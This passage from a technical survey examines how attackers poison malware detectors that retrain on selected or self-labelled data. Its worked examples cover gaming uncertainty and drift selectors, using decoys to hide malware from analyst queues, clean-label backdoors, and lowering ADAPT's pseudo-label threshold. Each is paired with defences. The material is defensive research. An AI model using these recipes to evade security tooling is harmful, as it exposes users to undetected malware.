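A labelling budget changes how much an attacker has to upload. If analysts label a few hundred files a month and only those files enter the training set, the attacker's share of the feed matters less than their share of the analysts' queue. The selector that fills that queue ranks files by features their senders control.

### How a selector ranks files

The most common method is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the files the classifier is least sure about. If $f(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives for file $x$ being malicious, Chen and colleagues write the uncertainty as

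$$U(x) = 1 - \max\big(f(x),\ 1 - f(x)\big).$$

A file with a probability of 0.97 or 0.03 scores 0.03, and one with a probability of 0.55 scores 0.45. The highest possible score is 0.5, for a file exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

Other selectors rank files by how little they resemble the training data. CADE, a drift detector for malware, uses an autoencoder to compress a file's features into a short list of numbers. Its training moves files of the same class closer together and different classes further apart, so the distance between two lists shows how different two files are. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from file $x$ to the centre of class $i$, and $\tilde d_i$ the median of this distance among the class's training files. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, give the drift score as

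$$D(x) = \min_i \frac{|d_i(x) - \tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i},$$

where $b$ is a fixed constant. A file at the median distance from one class scores 0, and a file at ten times the median distance from every class scores $9/b$. Because the formula takes the lowest value over all classes, a file counts as drifted only if it is unlike all of them. Some detectors use both kinds of evidence. He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, describe drift detection in general as combining the classifier's uncertainty with a measure of distance from the training data.

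Both methods save labelling effort, because labelling a file that the classifier already handles well improves it little. They also suit an attacker, who wants to supply files that change the next model. The attacker probably has to know more to place a file near a probability of 0.5 than to place one far from every class. The first requires a good estimate of $f(x)$, while almost any sufficiently odd file will achieve the second.

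### One per cent of the feed, half of the queue

Suppose a feed brings in 10,000 files a month and analysts label 200 of them. An attacker supplies 100 crafted files, or 1% of the feed. If all 100 are ranked above the ordinary files for labelling, they make up half of what the analysts label. A random sample of 200 files would include about two of them, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of including ten or more. To make up half of a random sample, the attacker would have to send as many files as everyone else combined.

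The effect on the training set is smaller but still considerable. In their main test, Chen and colleagues started with 30,533 labelled apps. If a vendor adds 200 files to a set of that size in a month and 100 of them are crafted, the crafted files make up 0.33% of the training set. If the vendor chose the files at random, the share would be below 0.01%. The Android backdoor built from real app code worked with about 100 poisoning samples, so a single month could be enough for such an attack.

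### Three uses of the same leverage

An attacker may want to get poison selected, waste the analysts' time, or keep real malware out of the queue.

The attacker needs poisoned files that score highly enough to be selected and also change the model in a way that helps the attacker. These requirements can conflict, because a change that makes a file rank higher may weaken its effect on the model. The attack can work even if the analysts label every file correctly, as in the clean-label backdoors of the previous section.

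Wasting analysts' time is easier, since the files only have to score highly. Tests of several labelling budgets by Chen and colleagues give an idea of the damage, because if crafted files take 100 of 200 places, analysts label the same genuine files as they would with a budget of 100. The table shows the average share of malware missed by Chen and colleagues' method and by a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling.

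| Labels left for genuine files each month | Own method, 2013–2018 | Linear classifier, 2013–2018 | Own method, 2020–2021 | Linear classifier, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 48.8% |

Losing half the budget raises the share of missed malware by about four percentage points in one case and not at all in another. Losing three quarters raises it by more than eight points for the linear classifier on the newer apps. These figures are based on the assumption that the crafted files neither help nor harm training. In reality, the files would also enter the training set and could do further damage.

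An attacker can keep malware out of the analysts' queue in two ways. One is to lower the malware's own score, either by making the classifier confident that it is benign or by making it look like ordinary training data. The other is to send decoys that rank above it. If analysts have a budget of $k$ samples and the malware would otherwise rank $r$th, $k - r + 1$ decoys are enough to push it out. With a budget of 200, malware ranked 150th needs 51 decoys.

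New malware sometimes stays out of the analysts' queue even when no attacker tries to keep it out. In June 2014, the ransomware family Mecor made up 47% of the malware that the classifiers missed in Chen and colleagues' test. Uncertainty sampling with the linear classifier picked no Mecor samples for the rest of the year, and accuracy stayed low. Chen and colleagues' own selector picked some that June, and accuracy recovered in July. Drift scores can fail in a similar way. A CADE-style autoencoder that Chen and colleagues trained placed about half the samples of one new family in or near the region of benign apps.

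*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) considers decoys in a different setting, the detection of attackers who misuse legitimate tools already installed on a computer. It suggests that an attacker could run many unusual commands before the real attack, making analysts less likely to investigate the malicious one. But it argues that analysts would investigate the computer that produced the decoys and probably find the attack anyway. This is plausible for commands, which come from the same compromised machine, but files in a public feed may have nothing in common except a sender's account.

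The paper also calls it unlikely that attackers could poison enough of the data, citing typical poisoning rates of 1% for backdoors and 10–20% for availability attacks. That argument works for components that train on every command, but it is weaker for those that train only on selected commands, because a small share of all commands can become a large share of the labeled ones. The paper did not test either argument.

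### From an early attack to an open problem

*Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) names intrusion detection and spam filtering as areas where attackers could exploit sample selection. It proposes an "adding attack" and a "deleting attack", both of which made selection less efficient for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats every feature as separate evidence. The adding attack is probably more realistic, because an outsider can add files to a feed but can rarely remove other people's.

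Two years later, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) set out the problem for the security field in *Adversarial Active Learning* and proposed a framework for experiments. They argued that security needs active learning more than most fields do because attackers keep trying to evade and confuse classifiers, so developers always need new labels.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) were sceptical about some of the early evidence. In *Adversarial Learning*, they examined an attack that placed crafted samples near the classifier's boundary, each chosen to do the most damage once labelled. The attacker had to know the classifier exactly after every round of labelling, as well as the true distribution of the data, which not even the defender knows. The example also had only two features. With tens of thousands of features, an attacker would need far more queries to locate the boundary, and would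 have to finish them before the next update.

This objection is strongest for a system that retrains after every label, as the paper's system did. A vendor that retrains monthly gives attackers a month to probe each model. The paper also suggests that the earlier attack may have depended on analysts mislabeling some samples. In its own experiments with artificial data and handwritten digits, poisoning could reduce accuracy even if every label was realistic, so the attack does not require incompetent analysts.

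In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied the warning to their own malware detector. An attacker could submit crafted apps, hope that the selector picks them, and let analysts label them correctly. Over time, these apps might move the detector's decision boundary enough to let other malware through. The researchers said that every active learning method in the literature carried this risk and that defending against it was an open problem.

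### Making poison look uncertain

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an attack called ALA to make poisoning samples more likely to be selected. They report attack success rates of up to 94%. However, they tested it only on images of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN), not on security data. They also gave the attacker full access to the current model, including its parameters.

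The attack plants a clean-label backdoor. Its trigger is a faint wave pattern laid over correctly labelled images of one class. For each image, ALA proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an image of the chosen class about which the model is already uncertain.
2. Make many slightly altered copies, for example with added noise, blur or a different brightness.
3. Add the trigger to each copy and measure the model's uncertainty.
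4. Keep the copy with the highest uncertainty, remove the trigger and repeat, up to 15 times.

Zhi and colleagues then let the system select 1% of a pool of new images in each of ten rounds. The table compares random selection with "least confidence", the many-class version of the formula $U(x)$ above. The last column gives the success rate when the researchers forced the system to select all the poison in the first round.

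| Images | Poison as share of pool | Poison selected by uncertainty | Success with uncertainty | Success with random selection | Success with all poison selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 85.4% | 33.6% | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 76.0% | 34.8% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
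| SVHN | 0.5% | 99.8% | 87.8% | 64.6% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 1.0% | 88.6% | 94.1% | 84.4% | 94.3% |

The 94% figure comes from images of house numbers, where the backdoor already succeeded in about 75% to 84% of cases with random selection. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that selection matters, because uncertainty sampling picked almost all the poisoned samples and roughly tripled the success rate at the lower poisoning rate.

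These results come close to the worked example. On CIFAR-10, poison made up 0.5% of the pool, and the first round selected 1% of the pool for labeling. That round picked 95.8% of the poison, so about 48% of the first batch of labels went to the attacker's images. With twice as much poison, that share was 82%. The pool may have helped the attack somewhat, because Zhi and colleagues filled it with distorted images that the model had misclassified rather than an ordinary stream of new data.

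Poisoned samples can be selected and still fail to create a working backdoor. When the trigger was changed to a small patch, uncertainty sampling selected 99.8% of the poisoned samples in the house-number dataset at the lower poisoning rate, but the backdoor succeeded only 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes.

The attack also failed to transfer between models. When Zhi and colleagues optimised images on one model and tried them on another with a different architecture or different random starting values, the poison was no more likely to be selected than in a random draw, and attack success fell to the level seen with random selection. Standard methods for improving transfer did not help. Even models of similar accuracy were uncertain about different images. Secrecy therefore gives some protection here, although it did little to stop attackers who targeted the labelling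 source. An attacker who can query a detector and see its scores might still find files it is uncertain about without a surrogate model.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a rule that compares the two most likely classes selected only 35.5% of the poison at the lower poisoning rate, far less than the least-confidence rule did. This apparent defence would not help a malware detector that has only two classes, benign and malicious, because both rules would then rank files by how close $f(x)$ is to 0.5 and pick the same files.

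In a separate study of images, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, Mendez (2025) compared adding poison before selection with adding it to samples the system had already selected. Poisoning after selection worked consistently better, even with little poison. Mendez notes that attackers can rarely alter samples after selection, so selection remains an obstacle for most outsiders.

### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

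Yang, Lie and Papernot did use malware. They studied a defender with a classifier and a drift detector, both of which the attacker has to get past. Analysts inspect the $k$ most drifted files and block any malware among them. The poison must look drifted so that analysts inspect it and it enters the training set, but the malware that comes later must not, or the analysts will catch it.

The same trigger can in principle meet both demands because the defender retrains the drift detector in between. The old detector scores the poison, and the new one, which was trained on the poison, scores the malware, so a pattern that looked strange in one month might look familiar two months later.

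The researchers used a set of Windows programs and a set of Android apps. For Windows, the defender began with 22,306 files, about a fifth of them malware, and set the inspection cut-off using a month with 6,212 files. In most tests $k$ was 500, or about 8% of that month's files. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could increase feature values but not decrease them. On Windows, the attacker could change only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues had found editable.

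To design a trigger, the attacker trained either a surrogate classifier, to look for changes that made malware appear benign, or a surrogate autoencoder, to look for changes that moved malware towards the centre of the benign class. The attacker then added the trigger to benign programs, which the defender labelled correctly and used to train new models.

With 100 inserted samples, about 0.3% of the balanced training set, the backdoor fooled the Windows classifier in 87.1% to 100% of cases, depending on the surrogate. This sounds like a very effective attack, but the same change to the malware already fooled the classifier without any poisoning. Yang and colleagues tested both, and the comparison puts the result in a different light:

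| Data and permitted change | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning | Samples inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, small change (limit 0.25) | 77.7–79.1% | 73.7–85.5% | 1,000 |
| Windows, large change (limit 1) | 95.6–100% | 87.1–100% | 100 |
| Android, up to 50 features | 71.2–72.2% | 86.9–87.8% | 4,000 |
| Android, up to 500 features | 94.9–98.9% | 99.3–99.98% | 500 |

The Windows limits apply to features scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each range covers three surrogates. For Windows, poisoning added little and sometimes lowered the success rate. It helped most clearly with small changes to Android apps, where it raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points but took 4,000 samples.

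These figures are for the classifier alone. When Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the malware also avoided inspection, adding more poison could lower the success rate. They attribute this to the autoencoder that measures drift. It is trained partly to rebuild each file's features from the compressed list, so it has to keep different files apart. The poisoned programs share a trigger but otherwise differ. As their number grows, the autoencoder needs more room to distinguish them, and there is little room near the centre of the benign class. It therefore learns to place files with the trigger further out, including the attacker's malware, which then looks drifted.

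Their measurements support this explanation in some cases. One autoencoder compressed each Windows file into eight numbers. With a trigger designed on a similar autoencoder, the average distance of triggered files from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoning samples to 2.33 with 1,000. With a trigger designed on a surrogate classifier, it hardly changed, from 1.77 to 1.67. A larger autoencoder that kept 128 numbers showed no such rise on Windows, which is consistent with limited room being the cause. But on Android, the larger autoencoder showed a bigger rise than the smaller one for triggers designed on autoencoders, so limited room is probably not the whole reason.

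The attacker's success also depended on the type of drift detector. Yang and colleagues tested Transcendent, which measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes and compares this with the training files. If an attacker changes malware so much that it lies far out on the benign side, CADE flags it because it is far from the centre of either class, but Transcendent may accept it because it is also far from the boundary. In tests without poison, large changes therefore often lowered the attacker's joint success against CADE, but a trigger designed on a surrogate classifier could do well against Transcendent.

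Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent compared files using the classifier's own last layer. Moving malware to the benign side of the classifier then also makes it look less drifted. A drift detector that uses the same representation of a file as the classifier is more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes. But He and colleagues criticise CADE for working independently of the classifier, since it can miss changes that matter to that particular model, and they report better drift detection when the two are linked.

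Yang and colleagues' poisoning tests were easier for the attacker than a real feed would be. Every sample they added to the training set came from the attacker. They chose the attacker's most drifted files, but these did not have to compete with genuine new files for a place in the queue. It is therefore still unknown whether the poison would look drifted enough to be selected. This matters especially for triggers meant to move files towards the benign centre, which could make benign programs look more ordinary and so less likely to be selected.

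The larger amounts of poison also exceed the monthly labelling budget. At 500 labels a month, inserting 4,000 samples would take eight months even if analysts labelled only the attacker's samples. The test with 100 samples is more realistic, since it would use a fifth of one month's budget.

### Random draws, diversity rules and limits per source

The simplest defense is to pick some files at random. If analysts reserve 100 of their 200 labels for a random draw from 10,000 files, an attacker with 200 crafted files can still take the other 100 labels, but the draw will include only about one of the attacker's remaining 100 files. Genuine files then receive nearly half the labels. Random draws also make malware harder to hide, because no change to a file can lower its 1% chance of being drawn. If the attacker releases 100 malware files, analysts have a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

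The drawback of choosing samples at random is that most of them do little to improve the classifier. In the Android data of Chen and colleagues, nine out of ten apps were benign, so a random draw of 100 would contain about 90 benign apps, most of them easy to classify.

A compromise is to vary the selection rule. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, describes a method that randomly chooses a rule each time it picks a sample. The rules include picking the most uncertain sample, the most unusual one, a random one and the one most likely to belong to a class of interest. If analysts review 200 samples and each rule picks a quarter of them, an attacker who targets only the uncertainty rule can supply about 50, even with hundreds of files. An attacker who makes separate files for the other rules can supply more.

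Miller and colleagues tested this defence in the 2017 study with artificial data and digits, and report that it defeated the attack without much loss in accuracy or learning speed. Zhi and colleagues' results with random selection offer some further support, since attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 25%. But on house numbers, the backdoor usually worked even when random selection picked only about a tenth of the poison. Neither study tested malware, and Zhi and colleagues only proposed randomising or combining selection rules as a defence against ALA.

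Diversity rules choose files that differ from each other, for example by grouping similar files and taking one from each group. They should work well against an attacker who uploads 100 near-copies of a file. They would work less well against poison like that of Yang and colleagues, where each sample comes from a different benign program and they share only the trigger. Zhi and colleagues suggest that attackers could adapt to diversity rules by optimising distances between samples instead of uncertainty, but they tested neither the rules nor the adapted attack.

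These studies also did not test limits on how many files each source can add to the queue. If each account can supply at most five files to the monthly queue, an attacker needs 20 accounts to place 100 files. That is a small obstacle on a service that accepts anonymous uploads, as VirusTotal did in the attacks on Microsoft, but much harder inside a company, where each source is a computer the attacker would have to compromise. The limit has to apply to places in the queue rather than to uploads, since a large software company may legitimately submit thousands of files.

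Zhi and colleagues also propose checking selected samples for anomalies. This check is difficult to combine with a drift detector, which selects files because they are unusual. Analysts could instead reject any file they cannot classify with confidence, as Miller and colleagues suggest. That would keep some poison out of the training set, but the analysts would already have spent time on it.

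## What repeated retraining does to poisoned data

A poisoning sample that gets into the training set can stay there for years, and each new model may learn from it again. Retraining could increase the damage if each poisoned model helps mislabel the next batch of files, or reduce it as correctly labelled files arrive. The outcome depends mostly on where the labels come from.

### How malware that evades one model trains the next

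Malware authors can create mislabelled training data without trying to poison anything. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites a finding that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results, and change the code until nothing detects it. Suppose a dataset builder collects the finished version straight away and labels as benign any file that no engine flags. The next model learns to treat such code as harmless and lets more of it through. If the vendor also uses its own model's verdicts as labels, this additional malware enters the training set as benign too.

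A single number $R$ can describe this feedback, where $R$ is the average number of new mislabelled files that each mislabelled file causes in the next round. $M$ initial mislabelled files lead to $MR^t$ new ones $t$ rounds later. With $R = 0.5$, 100 files cause another 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. With $R = 1.2$, the same 100 files lead to about 890 new ones in the twelfth round alone. Growth stops at the latest when the model misses all malware of that kind.

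A vendor can lower $R$ by rechecking labels before each round, since engines that all missed a file on the first day may recognise it a month later. Correcting a share $c$ of the wrong labels reduces the ratio to $R(1-c)$. With $R = 1.2$, correcting just over a sixth of them stops the growth. But rechecking also gives an attacker more chances to supply spoofed antivirus labels, and it doesn't help against a clean-label attack.

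### How long old poison lasts

Suppose a training set of 100,000 files contains 1,000 poisoning samples, all from the latest month, and the vendor then adds 5,000 clean files a month. The table compares a vendor that keeps every file with one that keeps only the newest 100,000.

| Months later | Poisoning rate, all files kept | Poisoning rate, newest 100,000 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
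| 12 | 0.63% | 1.00% |
| 20 | 0.50% | 0% |
| 60 | 0.25% | 0% |

A vendor that keeps all its training data dilutes the poison slowly but never removes it. With a sliding window, the poisoned share stays the same for 20 months, until the poisoned files drop out. Neither approach helps much against an attacker who keeps adding poison. If 50 of each month's 5,000 new files are poisoning samples, the poisoned share stays at 1% for the vendor that keeps everything, and returns to 1% in the sliding window after the first batch has dropped out.

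These figures describe the training data, and they closely match the effect on the model only if the vendor trains it from scratch. If the vendor updates last month's model instead, the new version also carries over whatever the old one learned from files the vendor has since discarded. Deleting a poisoned file then doesn't undo its effect, and the vendor may have to return to a model trained before the attack.

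Retraining from scratch and updating an existing model are both in use. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of detectors that label their own data, retrains decision trees from scratch but updates neural networks. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) updates its networks each month on only the 400 newest labels, because this raised F1 by 3.9 percentage points in the months used for tuning. For one of the other detectors tested, it uses the newest 5,000 labels, about a year's worth at 400 a month.

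*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring attacks by their timing. *Earliness* is how long ago the poisoning began, and *duration* is how long it lasted. The paper argues that these measure an attacker's effort better than the number of samples does when extra samples are easy to add. If a vendor trains from scratch on a 20-month window, poisoning that ended more than 20 months ago has no direct effect. It can still affect the new model indirectly if an earlier poisoned model labeled files that remain in the window.

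### One round of mislabelled malware

Dolejš and colleagues measured the first step of such a loop by training a detector on altered malware labelled benign. The most damaging version of the attack changed the files least, adding only a few imported functions. The other four versions added whole sections from benign programs.

| Training data | Poisoning rate | Malware caught | False alarms | Cut-off | AUC |
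|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.9922 |
| Smallest change | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.9918 |
| Four larger changes | 5.2–6.7% | 93.0–93.5% | 1.9–2.1% | 0.674–0.701 | 0.9922–0.9927 |

The AUC, or area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It doesn't depend on the cut-off above which the detector calls a file malicious. The AUC hardly changed here, so much of the loss seems to come from the higher cut-off.

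The cut-off may have risen because the researchers set it to target a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If they chose it using data that included the mislabelled malware, every such file with a high score would have counted as a false alarm and pushed the cut-off up. Barely altered malware still gets high scores, which would explain why the smallest change had the largest effect. Dolejš and colleagues offer a different explanation, that these files lie closer to the boundary between the classes.

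The model itself may have been damaged even though its AUC held steady. A loss of 8.7 percentage points in detection, confined to false alarm rates below 1%, would lower the AUC by at most 0.0009, and the measured drop was 0.0004. To settle the question, we would need the clean model's detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.9%, which the paper doesn't report. The counts are also small. A fifth of the 12,500 files were set aside for testing, and false alarms among them fell from about 40 to about 12.

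Whatever the cause, the stricter cut-off would matter if the detector labelled its own future training data. The share of malware it missed rose from 5.3% to 14.0%, so a vendor using it to label the next month's files would store about 2.6 times as much malware under the label "benign" as before. The experiment ended after one round, so it doesn't show whether this would happen. It also assumed from the start that files had been mislabelled. Dolejš and colleagues say that performance held up with correct labels, and a filter they tested would have kept out most of the more heavily altered files.

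### Recovery from flipped labels

Many poisoning experiments retrain models on poisoned data but do not follow them over time. For example, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels for eight kinds of model and retrained each one.

In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained three Android malware classifiers (a linear model, a random forest and a neural network) on apps from 2014 with some of the labels flipped. They then tested the classifiers month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Each month, they used uncertainty sampling to pick new apps to label and add to the training data. They flipped labels in 2% to 16% of the original training set and used labelling budgets of 2% to 16%.

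The researchers compared each poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean model. They called the poisoned model recovered when its F1 came within a chosen tolerance of the clean model's. The *intercept* is the time recovery takes, and the *recovery rate* is the share of the time that the poisoned model stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average intercept was nine months and the average recovery rate was 70%.

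With stricter tolerances, the average recovery rate fell to 53% (a tolerance of 0.01) and 42% (no tolerance). Two equally good models that differed only by chance would each lead about half the time, so 42% is better than it sounds. Heavier poisoning delayed recovery even when analysts labelled many apps. The choice of features also affected recovery, as McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) had reported in an earlier poster, *RPAL*. They found that the best-performing system did not necessarily recover best.

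A poisoned model counts as recovered here once it catches up with a model that was itself losing accuracy, so it can still miss a lot of malware. By 2018, apps from 2014 were little help in detecting current malware, whether their labels were right or wrong, so part of the gap between the two models may have closed because the old data stopped mattering.

The attack was also easy to recover from because it was an availability attack that poisoned the original training set only once. Contradictory labels tend to lower the model's confidence on the affected apps, so uncertainty sampling sends similar apps to analysts to label. A targeted attack can leave the model confident in its mistake, in which case uncertainty sampling may not select the affected apps for review.

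### When modified malware enters every monthly update

Herzog and colleagues tested a more persistent attacker. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on the first year of apps, then updated it every month with correct labels for 400 apps, usually chosen by uncertainty sampling.

The attacker copied code from benign apps into malware, up to 100 pieces per app, choosing the piece that most lowered the detector's score at each step. In one test, the modified malware never entered training. In another, it replaced the original malware in the monthly updates from January 2022 on. The table gives results for July 2022 to December 2024. "Evasion" is the share of malware that the detector would have caught without the changes but missed with them. F1 under attack counts that malware as missed.

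| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion, modified malware kept out | Evasion, modified malware used in updates | F1 under attack, kept out | F1 under attack, used in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.305 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LightGBM | 0.381 | 100% | 80.7% | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.381 | 100% | 82.9% | 0.005 | 0.072 |
| Simple neural network | 0.375 | 100% | 55.4% | 0.000 | 0.174 |
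| *DRMD* | 0.436 | 100% | 26.0% | 0.000 | 0.323 |
| Set-based network | 0.481 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 0.023 | 0.367 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0.384 | 0.384 |

Most of these detectors did much better when they learned from the modified malware than when they never saw it. The evasive files were correctly labelled, so the detectors learned to recognise the trick, and the retraining loop helped the defender here. This agrees with what Dolejš and colleagues say about correct labels.

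However, the updates didn't restore F1 to its level without an attack. Some of the gap comes from the remaining evasion, but training on modified malware may also have made some detectors worse at recognising ordinary malware. Herzog and colleagues mention that some detectors caught only a handful of malware samples a month, and they count evasion only among malware that a detector catches in its original form.

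In a further version, the attacker kept adding code until the detector classified the malware as benign with enough confidence to keep it out of the analysts' queue. This lowered the F1 of Chen and colleagues' method from 0.072 to 0.028 and that of LightGBM from 0.091 to 0.054, while *DRMD*'s rose slightly, to 0.341. In all these tests, malware that analysts didn't label stayed out of training, so the experiment leaves out the main route to amplification, in which a vendor stores missed malware as benign.

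MalSets, the researchers' own detector, resists the attack because added code can never lower its score. It treats an app as a set $S$ of features and computes

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

A neural network gives each feature $s$ a value $\phi_j(s)$ on each of 200 scales. The detector takes the highest value on each scale, multiplies it by a non-negative weight $w_j$, and adds the results to a constant $b$. An extra feature can't lower any of these maximums, so it can't lower the score, which is why the researchers call this approach monotone multiple-instance learning. A similar network without the restriction on the weights had a higher F1, 0.481, when nobody attacked it.

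The guarantee covers evasion of a trained model, but Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker might poison MalSets by adding features typical of malware to benign apps. The formula suggests why this could work well. Unlike an ordinary classifier, MalSets can't use an app's benign features to outweigh a suspicious one. To classify the poisoned app correctly, training has to lower the value or weight of the suspicious feature, or lower the constant for every app. Either change would also help real malware evade detection.

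### Backdoors over several rounds

The malware backdoor studies described earlier don't follow a poisoned model through a series of updates, so they provide little evidence about later rounds. Yang and colleagues' study of drift detectors comes closest, but its defender retrains only once, from scratch. Zhi and colleagues' attack on active learning ran for ten rounds, but it used images.

The simple trigger formula from the section on backdoors suggests that adding clean files doesn't weaken a backdoor whose trigger is unique, because the formula counts only files that carry the trigger.

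Using the backdoor can weaken it quickly. In the earlier example with 6,000 poisoning samples, the trigger cut the malware's predicted probability of being malicious to about 2%. If the vendor adds 40 pieces of triggered malware to the training set with correct labels, the probability rises to 50%, and with 400 it rises to 91%. But if the vendor labels the same malware as benign, the backdoor stays as strong as before.

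The source of the labels therefore matters even for a clean-label backdoor. The trigger was built to fool one classifier, so outside antivirus engines may still recognise the malware. If a vendor takes its labels from those engines, its model could lose the backdoor within a few rounds of retraining. If the vendor instead uses uncertainty sampling to choose files for analysts, a file given a 2% probability of being malware looks like a clear case and probably never reaches them. An attacker who uses the backdoor only a few times also gives the vendor fewer examples to learn from.

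A backdoor may last longest in a model that the vendor updates without going back to old data. Take a linear classifier that gives the trigger its own yes-or-no feature $x_j$. Each training file with label $y$ and predicted probability $f(x)$ changes that feature's weight in proportion to

$$(f(x) - y)\,x_j.$$

For a file without the trigger, $x_j$ is 0, so training on that file doesn't change its weight, except through any weight decay. New data can therefore correct many other errors without removing the backdoor. In a neural network, features share weights, so ordinary updates might gradually erase the backdoor, but they might not.

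### Detectors that label their own training data

After the first round, some detectors train on their own predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, instead of outside labels. According to Alam and colleagues, this is appealing because sandboxes have long queues, analysts are scarce, and users are exposed to new malware while the vendor waits for labels. But if the model mislabels a file and trains on that label, it becomes more confident in the mistake. Researchers call this *self-poisoning*, and it can happen without an attacker.

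The best-known case is DroidEvolver, which combined five linear models and used their joint verdicts to update them. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) repeated its evaluation after removing sources of bias and found that performance soon collapsed. They built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, but still warned of feedback loops with "catastrophic effects on performance". *MORPH* (2024) found that updating DroidEvolver++ lowered its F1 by 2.65% compared with not updating it.

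Alam and colleagues compared several such methods on five datasets. The table shows average F1 for two kinds of decision-tree model. The "adaptive" forest learns continuously from its own labels. ADAPT, which the researchers developed, is more cautious.

| Dataset | Random forest, never updated | Adaptive forest, own labels | XGBoost, never updated | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
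| Android, 2020–2021 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 0.468 | 0.611 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows, 2020 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows, 2018 | 0.863 | 0.697 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF, 2012 | 0.980 | 0.297 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

The adaptive forest did better than the fixed one on three datasets and failed badly on the other two. On the Windows files from 2018, it ended up flagging 92% of benign programs, and on the PDF files it missed 80% of malware. Another method, Insomnia, worked for about two years on the older Android data before its performance dropped sharply.

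ADAPT reduces the risk by keeping the original labelled data in every round and using a pseudo-label only if the model is confident enough. It also trains on blends of two files with blended labels, which makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because errors spread rapidly when malware changes a lot. *MORPH* reports that active learning, in which people label selected samples, can reduce the harm from wrong pseudo-labels.

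The mistakes measured in these tests arose by themselves, but an attacker could cause them deliberately without fooling any antivirus engine or analyst. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), a study from outside malware detection, an attacker who could add only unlabelled data needed to control 0.1% of it. According to the paper, clean-label attacks on ordinary training need 1% of the labelled data to achieve the same goal.

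In a malware feed, the attacker might upload a chain of files, each slightly more like the malware than the one before. The model labels the first files benign with high confidence, is retrained on them, and then labels the next ones benign with high confidence too. This resembles the slow poisoning of traffic detectors, except that here the detector itself supplies the false labels.

An attacker might also influence how confident the model has to be. ADAPT moves its threshold for benign labels, $\tau$, towards the average confidence $\mu$ of the month's benign predictions:

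$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.90$ and $\mu = 0.95$. The new threshold is 0.925, so a piece of malware that the model classifies as benign with 90% confidence gets no label. Now suppose the attacker adds files that the model classifies as benign with only 55% confidence, until they make up a fifth of its benign predictions. The average $\mu$ drops to 0.87 and the threshold to 0.885, so the malware enters the training set as benign. The attacker's own files fall below the threshold and stay out of the training set, so a check of that set would not find them.

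## Vetting samples before they enter the training set

*Sample vetting* means checking a sample's origin, label and effect on the model before admitting it to the training set. A vendor would normally run the quick checks on every file and the slower ones only on files that remain doubtful. Each check relies on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from ordinary data, and an attacker who knows that assumption can try to craft samples that violate it.

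### Where a file came from

The first check needs only a record of who submitted each file, when, and through which service. Yang and colleagues, whose Bi-Iocane attack causes antivirus engines to give false labels, advise dataset builders to keep such records and to separate public submissions from trusted internal collections. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies also recommend tracking where training data came from, and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed a file since the vendor collected it, but they can't show whether the file was already poisoned.

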